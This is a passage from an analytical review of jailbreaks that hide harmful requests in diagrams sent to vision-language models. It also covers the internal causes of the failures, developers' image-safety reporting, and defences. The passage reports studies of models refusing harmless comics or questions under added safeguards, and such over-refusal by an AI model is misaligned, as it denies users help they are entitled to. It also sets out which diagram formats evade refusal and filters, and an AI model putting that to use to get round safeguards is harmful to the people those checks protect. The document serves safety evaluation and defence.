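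The models may still have a visual safety mechanism that is spread over too many neurons for this kind of search to find. The study tried to test this by removing the directions that best separated harmful from safe inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 6. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53.

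The study concludes that safety is concentrated in a few directions for text and spread over many for images. Its neuron counts are better evidence for this than its comparison of what happens when those directions are removed. Removing the five text directions had so little effect that they can't account for most of the model's refusals. For images, removing 50 random directions lowered refusal by 25 points, about half as much as removing the directions the study had selected.

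The neuron results also have limits. In the two Qwen3.5 models, switching off the text neurons mostly removed stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" rather than the decision to refuse. At least eight of the ten models had refused each of the 472 requests as text, so the comparison covers only requests on which text-based refusal already worked well.

The word-based explanation partly fits flowcharts, because their labels break a request into short phrases, so the words that would give the request away may no longer appear together. Rewording also raised the attack success rate in the graph study, even without an image.

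But Qwen2-VL gave far more harmful answers when Zhang, Sun and colleagues joined the boxes of text with arrows. The words were the same with and without the arrows, so they can't explain the difference.

### Does reading a diagram draw attention away from safety?

Luo and colleagues propose structural cognitive overload as an explanation. They looked for it inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision using three kinds of measurement.

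The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. In each layer, the model gives the N tokens of its input weights a₁ to a_N that add up to 1, and a larger weight means that more of that token's information enters the mix. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) and on the image:

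system share = sum of the weights on system-prompt tokens

image share = sum of the weights on image tokens

They measured these shares when the model was about to produce the first token of its answer. With dense graphs, the system share was close to zero in nearly all layers of Qwen2.5-VL. The image share was up to six times as large as the system share, roughly ten times the ratio for the text comparisons. They also calculated how widely the model spread its attention:

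normalised entropy = −(1 / log N) × sum of (aᵢ log aᵢ)

This measure is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if every token gets the same amount. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the graphs was unusually concentrated in the first few layers and then spread out. Llama also had a very low system share, and in its deeper layers attention was more scattered for the graphs than for harmful text.

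For the second measurement, they used t-SNE, which arranges points from many dimensions on a flat map so that similar points tend to stay close together. In the late layers, the harmful graphs formed a cluster separate from harmful text and harmful rendered text. The third measurement, cosine similarity to the refusal direction, was strongly positive for harmful text but close to zero for the graphs, for instance between layers 20 and 26 of Qwen2.5-VL.

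Luo and colleagues propose that these results form a causal chain in which reading the graph takes attention from the safety instructions, this moves the activations into a region that safety training hardly covered, and the refusal direction then stays inactive. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they don't establish that any step causes the next.

Part of the shift in attention comes from the number of tokens alone. Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens, the rest of the input has another 50, and the model gives every token equal weight. The system prompt then gets 50% of the attention. If an image of 950 tokens replaces the other 50, the system prompt gets 5% and the image gets 19 times as much, even though every token still has equal weight. A ratio of six therefore doesn't show that anything has crowded out the safety instructions.

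Attention weights also don't measure influence, because a token's contribution depends on the information it carries as well as its weight, and earlier layers may already have copied information from the system prompt into other tokens. To test whether attention affects refusal, researchers would have to raise the weights on the system prompt while the model reads a graph and see whether it refuses more often.

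Refusal probably doesn't depend so heavily on the system prompt. Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a model can refuse without being told to. Guo and colleagues added no system prompts in their safety tests, and Qwen3-Omni still refused about 79% of the spoken requests it understood. When Luo and colleagues added a system instruction to check images for harmful intent, all six of their main models gave fewer harmful answers, so those models apparently weren't too overloaded to use it.

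The other two measurements have similar problems. Graphs look different from sentences, so they could form their own cluster on a map for reasons unrelated to safety. As flowchart B showed, a cosine similarity near zero doesn't have to mean the refusal signal is gone. Luo and colleagues also computed their refusal direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it reflects the difference in subject as well as the decision to refuse.

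The biggest problem for the theory is the choice of models. The dense graphs succeeded least on these two small models, which Luo and colleagues attributed to the models understanding too little to become overloaded. Yet they also report finding overload in both. Either Llama gave few harmful answers because it wasn't overloaded, in which case its activations aren't evidence of how overload works, or it was overloaded and this led to harmful answers in only about one case in six.

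Poor reading is the simpler explanation for Llama's low ASR, and it could also explain Llama's activations. If Llama couldn't make out the requests, its activations would stay away from the refusal direction regardless of its attention. It would be much more informative to take only the graphs each model understood and compare those it refused with those it answered harmfully. Guo and colleagues' measure of separability makes roughly this comparison.

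### Does safety training cover fewer kinds of input than capability training?

In *Jailbroken*, a 2023 study of text attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described a more general problem they called mismatched generalisation. A model learns to handle many kinds of input during its main training, but its safety training covers only some of them. It can then understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

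Diagrams fit this description because the training data for image tasks contain so few refusals. This account is compatible with the internal ones. The lack of examples could explain why a model might never have learned to refuse harmful flowcharts, while drift or reliance on words would be how that gap appears inside the model.

If mismatched generalisation is right, training a model on more refusals of requests in a familiar form should do little to make it refuse requests in an unfamiliar one. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with ordinary questions about images and with grounding requests, which ask the model to mark where something is in the picture. One version of the model was trained on refusals only for ordinary questions, along with many harmless grounding requests. It refused harmful grounding requests barely more often than the model had before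 safety training. As mismatched generalisation predicts, it had learned to carry out grounding requests but not when to refuse them.

Refusal transferred better in the reverse direction. When the training contained refusals only for grounding requests, the model refused more harmful requests of both kinds, though it also refused more harmless questions.

Guo and colleagues give another example of partial transfer. For comparison with ReGap, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 1,000 examples from VLGuard, a collection of image-and-text safety data, and, in a separate run, on 1,000 examples from SPA-VL, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones.

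| ASR for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Images | Speech and other audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 82.1% | 56.6% | 65.6% |
| After VLGuard | 34.1% | 37.4% | 72.8% |
| After SPA-VL | 63.2% | 45.8% | 88.6% |

Training on images also improved refusal of harmful requests in audio, although neither collection contains audio. But it made refusal of harmful requests in video worse, even though video is much more like images than audio is, so it is hard to predict whether training on photographs and rendered text would carry over to flowcharts. These results come from one small model trained on little data, and training on larger collections might transfer more reliably.

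ReGap made the models refuse many more image requests without any new training, so they must already have learned much of what they needed from text. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that missing safety data can't be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the learning didn't transfer to images, and narrow training data remain a plausible reason.

### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

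The explanations predict different effects from controlled changes to a harmful diagram. The table assumes that the model can read every version equally well.

| Change to the diagram | If images cause drift | If refusal depends on words | If reading uses up attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same graph as typed markup | More refusals | Little change | More refusals if the image tokens are to blame, but not if the structure is |
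| Keep the graph but make the labels state the request openly | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| Keep the labels but remove the links | Little change | Little change | More refusals |

The arrow experiment on Qwen2-VL comes close to the last row. Overloaded attention is unlikely to explain its result, although it seems to at first, because flowcharts with a single step worked almost as well on that model. The arrows may instead signal that the task is to explain a diagram, which could make the result a case of mismatched generalisation, but nobody has tested this directly.

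None of these tests requires access to a model's activations, so researchers could run them on GPT, Claude and Gemini. The tests would be useful because there are reasons for and against extending the internal findings to those models. In favour, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found the same imbalance between text and visual neurons in models trained on images and text together as in models that gained vision later, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from one way of attaching an image encoder.

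However, the commercial models may have had far more refusal training with images, and they run behind filters that don't appear in their activations. The open models also differ widely from one another. The same correction for drift lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench by 63 points in Qwen2.5-Omni but by only 4 points in MiniCPM, so even a well-supported result from one open model may be weak evidence about another.

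## What do the developers test and report for image inputs?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can test their models with the surrounding filters switched off, which outside researchers usually can't do. They publish some of their results in system cards, which Google calls model cards. OpenAI and Google both report tests on harmful requests that contain images. But OpenAI doesn't mention diagrams when it describes these tests for GPT-6 Astra, and Google gives no separate result for diagrams in its cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

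### OpenAI

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI describes a single network that accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video, and outlines the outside testing and safeguards that preceded the release. The image scores comparable with those of newer models come from later tests, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. These tests combine text and images in requests that OpenAI's policies disallow, and check whether the model's answer is safe.

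The scores in the table come from *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. GPT-5 main is the faster version of GPT-5, and GPT-5 thinking reasons before it answers.

| Safety score, % | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
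| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

These figures are second-hand and don't include the number of requests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the scores are shares of safe answers, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to at most 5.4% of the requests in any category, and GPT-5 to at most 3.2%. By contrast, Luo and colleagues reported harmful answers to 93% and 95% of their dense graphs.

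The scores are much closer to Zhang, Ge and colleagues' results for a technical drawing sent with an openly harmful question, which got harmful answers from these two models at most 5% of the time. OpenAI's image tests therefore probably consist mostly of direct requests, whose intent is easy to recognize. A high score on them suggests that a model handles ordinary misuse well, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles deliberately restructured requests.

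OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of image test for a newer model. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares it with throughout the card. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The Astra card reports a "safe completion rate", which is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies don't disallow. OpenAI's online evaluations hub defines an older pair of metrics, one for whether the model avoided unsafe output and one for whether it complied with a harmless request. The new name is easy to misread, because a flat refusal counts as a safe completion just as a careful partial answer does. The rate therefore doesn't show how often Astra gives partial help. A response that misreads the image can also count as safe, so a model that couldn't read flowcharts at all might score close to 100% on harmful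 ones.

OpenAI says it runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. If it tested its earlier models the same way, filters can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so much worse in the graph study than in OpenAI's own tests, since filters should have improved the study's results.

OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training) are more demanding. Attacker models generated a fixed set of prompts about biological threats, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so the results are some evidence of how well the training generalises. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals.

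In a second jailbreak test, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so more attempts make the test harder. OpenAI could run a set of diagrams through both tests, and the results would be much more informative than another overall image score.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so two researchers could send the same flowchart and get different answers. Sending hundreds of harmful requests from one account might get the account flagged and change the results, although OpenAI doesn't describe such a case.

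### Google

Google's model cards mostly report how safety results have changed from an earlier model, rather than the results themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes an automated test called "Image to Text Safety", which measures whether answers to image inputs follow Google's safety policies. Gemini 3 Pro's result was 3.1 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on this test and 10.4 points lower on the equivalent test with text inputs.

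The Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't indicate whether higher or lower is better on these two measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) marks both as "lower is better", which suggests that they count violations. If the same is true of the older card, Gemini 3 Pro broke the policies less often than its predecessor with text, but slightly more often with images.

That would fit the idea that improvements in refusing text don't fully carry over to images, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small change on an automated test. Google's reviewers also found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

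It is hard to know how much the change matters without the starting rate. An increase of 3.1 points could take a violation rate from 1% to 4.1%, or from 40% to 43.1%. We can't add up the changes from successive cards either, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Google reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, had the same violation rate on images as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its violation rate on text was 1.17 points higher, and its rate of unjustified refusals, Google's term for over-refusal, was 0.84 points higher.

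Google publishes absolute scores for how well its models read charts. Its model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash lists a score of 84.5% without tools on CharXiv, which tests whether models can combine information from complex charts. The card also lists 85.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 77.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. CharXiv uses data charts rather than flowcharts, but these scores make it less likely that recent models are safe from harmful requests drawn as diagrams merely because they can't read the diagrams.

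These safety results should not be applied to Gemini 4 Argon, which has its own model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists that card as last updated on 13 October 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic measures safety by the harmless response rate, the share of requests violating its usage policy that get a harmless response. In its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported an overall rate of 98.76% on single requests in English, with 98.45% in standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking. As with OpenAI's metric, a response doesn't have to be a refusal to count as harmless. The overall rate can't show how Claude responds to diagrams.

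The newer cards report mixed changes. Claude Opus 5 kept a high harmless response rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, although Anthropic found some of its answers in longer conversations too detailed. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also over-refused more.

Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

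Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API (the interface that software uses) without a system prompt. Researchers usually test models through an API, so Claude may perform somewhat worse in their tests than it does on claude.ai.

With some Claude models, the answer may come from a different model than the one the user chose. Anthropic placed classifiers around Claude Fable 5 that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outside test of Fable 5 on such requests could partly measure Opus 4.8. If the request were drawn as a diagram, the result would also depend on whether the classifiers recognised the diagram's subject.

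Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers cautious. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two products are the same model with different levels of safeguards. If researchers sent the same diagrams to both, any systematic difference in the answers would probably come from the safeguards rather than the model's training. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes, so most outside researchers couldn't run this test.

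### How the same answer gets different scores

Suppose a user uploads a flowchart from a bank's fraud-prevention leaflet. It shows the stages of a common text-message scam and includes a sample message. The user asks the model to describe the picture, which is a harmless request.

The provider's policy is to explain how such scams work without reproducing messages that someone could reuse. The model follows this policy by describing each stage, pointing out the warning signs and noting that it left out the wording of the sample message. Researchers could score this answer in several ways.

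| Question the researchers ask | Score |
|---|---|
| Did the model decline any part of the task? | Refusal |
| Did it do the harmless part and warn about the rest? | Safe completion |
| Did it fully comply with a harmless request? | Failure (over-refusal) |
| Did it avoid content that the provider's policy disallows? | Pass |

If someone mistakenly included this leaflet in a set of harmful requests, a study that counts everything except an open refusal as a successful attack would probably record another failure by the model. A model trained to decline anything about fraud would do better in that study, but it would do worse on a test of over-refusal and give customers less help with spotting scams.

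Filters outside the model can change the score again, depending on how a study counts blocked requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also mentions offline detection of misuse, which can lead the company to act against a user later but doesn't change the answer that a researcher scores.

Providers also disagree with researchers about which requests are harmful. Google's main list of content that Gemini shouldn't produce includes medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, but not medical advice in general, and it doesn't mention legal or financial advice. Luo and colleagues counted answers to requests for medical, legal and financial advice as successful attacks, so some of Gemini's "failures" may have been answers that Google wanted it to give.

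### DUAL-Bench

Most attack studies don't measure safe completion. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) measured both safe completion and refusal, using pictures of written instructions rather than diagrams. The typed message was always "Describe the image." Half of the instructions were harmful, and the other half were harmless versions with the same structure.

The benchmark has 100 harmful instructions in each of 12 categories, including fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful elements, and two other models checked these versions. Each of the 2,400 instructions appears as one original picture and five altered ones, for 14,400 pictures in total. The alterations include a different background, a rotation, smaller lettering and a change of language, and they test whether a model behaves the same way when the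 picture changes but its meaning doesn't.

The researchers' ideal response is a safe completion, in which the model describes the harmless parts of the picture, such as its layout and background, and warns about the harmful instruction without repeating it in detail. Judge models labelled each answer as a direct answer or a refusal, and separately as a safe completion or not. The table gives the main results for all 18 models, none of which is a Claude model.

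| Model | Refused, harmless instruction | Refused, harmful instruction | Safe completion, harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 58.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
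| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 20.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 1.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.4% |

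Except for Llama 4 Scout, the models hardly ever refused to describe a harmless instruction, so the refusals in the next column are mostly reactions to the harmful wording rather than to pictures of text. Each of the three Gemini models refused less than 14% of the harmful pictures, while the Llama models' refusal rates ranged from 7% to 70%.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful pictures and almost never gave a safe completion, while GPT-5 refused only 2.8% and answered the other 97.2% directly. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model refused most often. Similarly, GPT-5 mini was the safest of the three OpenAI models in the comic study.

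Some of the responses counted as refusals are probably safe completions. Every model's refusal rate is at least as high as its safe completion rate, and the human baseline scores 100% on both. This makes sense if the first set of labels counts a partial answer with a warning as an indirect refusal. If so, most of GPT-5's few refusals may have been helpful answers, while almost none of GPT-4.1's were, a difference that can't be seen from the refusal rate alone.

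Ren, Nakov and Naseem conclude that models either refuse too readily or generate dangerous content without any defence. The second claim seems too strong for this test. Their OCR-based baseline is counted as directly answering 99% of the harmful pictures, so plain transcription seems to be enough to count as a direct answer. Transcription repeats words already in the user's picture, and the researchers themselves accept that this is less risky than carrying out the instruction.

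The 97.2% figure for GPT-5 shows that the model rarely gave the warning the researchers wanted, but it isn't an attack success rate. Whether GPT-5 should have given the warning is a policy question. For example, a blind user who asks what a sign says needs the exact words, even if they are offensive.

Describing a harmful flowchart could do more harm than describing a harmful written instruction. A written instruction may ask for a procedure without giving any steps, but a flowchart can contain the steps, and a faithful description would turn them into readable instructions. If the model also filled gaps in the chart from its own knowledge, the user would learn something new. DUAL-Bench doesn't test this, but a similar experiment with flowcharts would show whether models can distinguish describing a harmful diagram from completing it.

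### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a broader comparison, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless requests about the same subjects. The index combines four public evaluations with one the company developed, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when attacked with common techniques.

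The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids much of the disagreement about safe completions, because there is usually less reason to give partial help with the requests that remain. However, readers can learn little from the index about the borderline cases where providers' policies differ most.

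The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Under a hypothetical weighting that counts refusals double, a model that refused 96% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would score 89, as would a model that refused 88% and answered 91%. A school might prefer the first model, while a security researcher who keeps running into unnecessary refusals might prefer the second.

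Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the providers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A commercial model's refusals can therefore include blocks by the provider's filters, so a higher score isn't necessarily evidence of better refusal training. The setup is still a reasonable way to simulate what a determined user could do with each model.

One component of the index is based on OR-Bench, a collection of sensitive but harmless requests that Ren, Nakov and Naseem list as text-only. Even if other components included images, readers couldn't tell from the combined score how a model handles flowcharts.

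### Do the diagram results apply to current models?

The models in the diagram studies are no longer the providers' flagships. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's releases, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest commercial models in the flowchart and graph studies were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Studies of other images used slightly newer models, testing GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on comics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on technical drawings.

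OpenAI's newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did well against attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so its robustness may extend to other unfamiliar kinds of request. It would take a separate test to show whether these include diagrams.

But newer models aren't always safer. In every condition of the technical drawing study, attacks succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 also did somewhat worse on single harmful requests than other recent models, and Gemini 3 Pro may have gotten slightly worse on images.

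The safeguards also keep changing. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the cybersecurity and biology safeguards are supposed to be as robust as before. If both claims are right, Fable 5.2 would refuse less often in a test with many borderline requests without being less safe.

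Running the published diagrams on current models would be a useful start, but it would probably overstate how well they refuse harmful requests. A newer model might do better on Luo and colleagues' graphs only because nobody had adapted the graphs to that model. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacker models had designed to work on earlier GPT models. Providers may also have trained their models on published examples. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run fresh diagrams on both old and new models while the old ones are still available.

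## Which safeguards restore refusal, and what do they cost?

A provider whose model answers harmful requests drawn as diagrams can retrain it or put safeguards around it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 15 defences by where they act. Some check or change the request before the model receives it, and others check the finished answer. A few intervene in the model's computation while it writes the answer, and the rest retrain the model.

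The attacks in their collection include rendered text and composite pictures but no flowcharts. The direct evidence comes from the two main diagram studies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested two input filters and two versions of an added safety instruction on their flowcharts, and Luo and colleagues tested a different instruction on their dense graphs.

### Filters that check the request

Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier from Meta, labels the image and the typed message together as safe or unsafe. JailGuard makes several altered versions of the input, gives them to the early open model MiniGPT-4, and compares the answers. Large differences suggest an attack, because many attacks stop working when their input changes slightly.

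| ASR on flowcharts | No safeguard | Llama Guard 3 Vision | JailGuard | AdaShield, fixed | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 28% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 84% | 86% | 12% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 92% | 78% | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% | 82% | 82% | 10% | 6% |
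| InternVL-2.5 | 90% | 80% | 78% | 4% | 2% |
| **Average** | **58.6%** | **51.7%** | **51.4%** | **6.9%** | **1.7%** |

Neither filter helped much. Of the 350 combinations of model and request, 205 led to a harmful answer without a safeguard and 181 did with Llama Guard.

The best-of-three rule makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are, because a filter stops a request only if it catches every chart that would have worked. Llama Guard stopped about 12% of the otherwise successful requests. If its decisions on the three layouts were independent, it could have caught up to 49% of the individual charts, since 0.49³ is about 0.12. The true figure is probably much nearer 12%, because the three charts share the same labels.

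Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because flowcharts are mostly text, while these detection methods are better suited to visual content. *SingGuard* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since Llama Guard 3 Vision doesn't seem to be especially good with visual content either. When given pictures without any typed message, it had an F1 score of 0.0025 for weapons and 0.19 for violence. It scored 0.65 on hateful memes, but recognising those usually requires reading the words in the picture.

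Llama Guard 3 Vision may have been unable to read the charts. Meta built it on Llama 3.2 11B, which did very poorly on Ye and colleagues' questions about harmless flowcharts.

JailGuard probably has a different problem. Gemini gave harmful answers to most of the flowcharts in every layout, so small changes to an image may not change the answers enough for JailGuard to detect the attack. MiniGPT-4 may also have read the charts too poorly for its answers to be informative.

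There is little evidence yet of how newer image-aware classifiers handle diagrams. In *SingGuard*'s tests, Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the image datasets. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a classifier for text, images, video and audio that writes out its reasoning before labeling the request and the answer. Its image test sets include VLGuard, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe, none of which is a collection of diagrams.

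Another approach, roughly the one used by an earlier safeguard called ECSO, is to turn the image into text and have the model judge the text instead. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that ECSO reduced the attack success rate of rendered-text attacks on LLaVA-1.5 to about 10%, but did little against attacks that rely mainly on the typed text. With a flowchart, its success would depend on whether the text version kept the arrows as well as the labels.

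A filter can also check the model's activations. HiddenDetect, one of the methods in Jia and colleagues' collection, flags a request when the activations line up with the refusal direction. It would probably miss many dense graphs, whose activations had a cosine similarity near zero with that direction in two open models Luo and colleagues tested. Correcting activation drift first, as ReGap does, might make such a detector more useful, but both methods need access to the model's internals.

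### Adding a safety instruction

AdaShield adds a warning to the typed message and leaves the model to decide whether to refuse. The fixed version uses the same warning every time, while in the adaptive version a second language model, Vicuna 13B, rewrites the warning to suit the input.

On the flowcharts, AdaShield worked far better than either filter. Its adaptive version cut Gemini's harmful answers from 47 of the 50 requests to two. The rate for the three open models fell from 90% or more to at most 6%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude gave no harmful answers with it, though Claude had given only two without it.

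To measure how much the safeguards weaken the models on ordinary tasks, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the models on MM-Vet, a benchmark of harmless questions about images. It scores recognition, reading text, general knowledge, writing, spatial understanding and maths.

| MM-Vet score | No safeguard | AdaShield, fixed | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
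| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 38.8 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.0 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 |

The adaptive version was safer on average than the fixed one and had a smaller mean loss, 6.4 points compared with 8.6. But whether it is worth using depends heavily on the model. With it, GPT-4o mini lost 9 points and answered five fewer requests harmfully, while Gemini lost 4.3 points and answered 45 fewer harmfully.

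A model can lose points by refusing or by giving a worse answer, so these losses aren't refusal rates. In GPT-4o mini, the adaptive version lowered the recognition score from 53.0 to 40.5 and the knowledge score from 45.7 to 33.9, but the text-reading score only from 68.2 to 66.4. It might therefore reduce performance less on harmless flowcharts than on photographs, although MM-Vet doesn't test this directly.

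*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) may explain some of the losses. It found that a safety instruction can push a model towards refusal even though its activations still contain the visual evidence it needs to answer. Adjusting those activations reduced unnecessary refusals and recovered correct answers without retraining. If the same happens with AdaShield, the models haven't become worse at reading images, and the loss may be partly reversible.

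Safeguards make models refuse harmless requests much more often when those requests resemble harmful ones. Tan and colleagues tested three defences on their comics, each of which had a harmful and a harmless version on the same sensitive subject. The defences were AdaShield, Attack-as-Defense and self-reflection, in which the model reviews and rewrites its own answer.

AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense raised the refusal rate on harmless comics by more than 80 percentage points in several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, which had refused none before. A request probably counts as refused if the model refuses any of its comics, which would inflate the rate. Still, some smaller models refused a comic whose only request was how to introduce yourself.

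The Gemini models still gave many harmful answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most vulnerable. Self-reflection hardly increased refusals of harmless comics, but it usually prevented fewer harmful answers.

Part of AdaShield's apparent success may come from over-refusal. In *DefenSee* (2025), both versions of AdaShield lowered a LLaVA model's ASR on MM-SafetyBench to zero, from 25.7% on health questions and 32.7% on legal questions. MM-SafetyBench counts answers with a disclaimer as safe in these categories, so the model may have started adding disclaimers, or it may have stopped answering questions that many providers want it to answer.

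A provider could preserve more of a model's usefulness by adding a safeguard only when a request looks risky. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested a method that does this by injecting harmless content into the input. On rendered text, it lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's attack success rate from 28.0% to 10.5%, while the model's usefulness score fell only from 59.2 to 58.9. To work on flowcharts, the method would first have to recognise which ones are risky, and the input filters were bad at this.

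### Why did the intent-first instruction help less?

Luo and colleagues instruct the model to summarise the request in the image and judge whether fulfilling it would break the model's safety policies. They tell it to answer only if the request is clearly safe, and otherwise to refuse or offer a safer, more general response.

| ASR on 20 requests drawn as dense graphs | No instruction | Intent-first instruction |
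|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 95% |

The largest improvements are five requests out of 20, and Gemini and Qwen each improved by one request. The size of each effect is therefore very uncertain, though all six models improved.

AdaShield's instruction nearly eliminated harmful answers, while this one left most of them, even though the two seem similar. The difference in the diagrams is probably the main reason. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' flowcharts contained the original harmful request along with the steps, so a model that looked for harm could find it stated openly. Luo and colleagues had reworded their requests first, so a model could follow the intent-first instruction, summarise the graph in its disguised form, and conclude that it was safe.

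The choice of requests may also explain some of the remaining failures. If the 20 requests had the same mix as the full set, six asked for advice that a model may reasonably consider safe. But GPT-5 still gave harmful answers to 14 of the 20, so those six can't account for all the failures.

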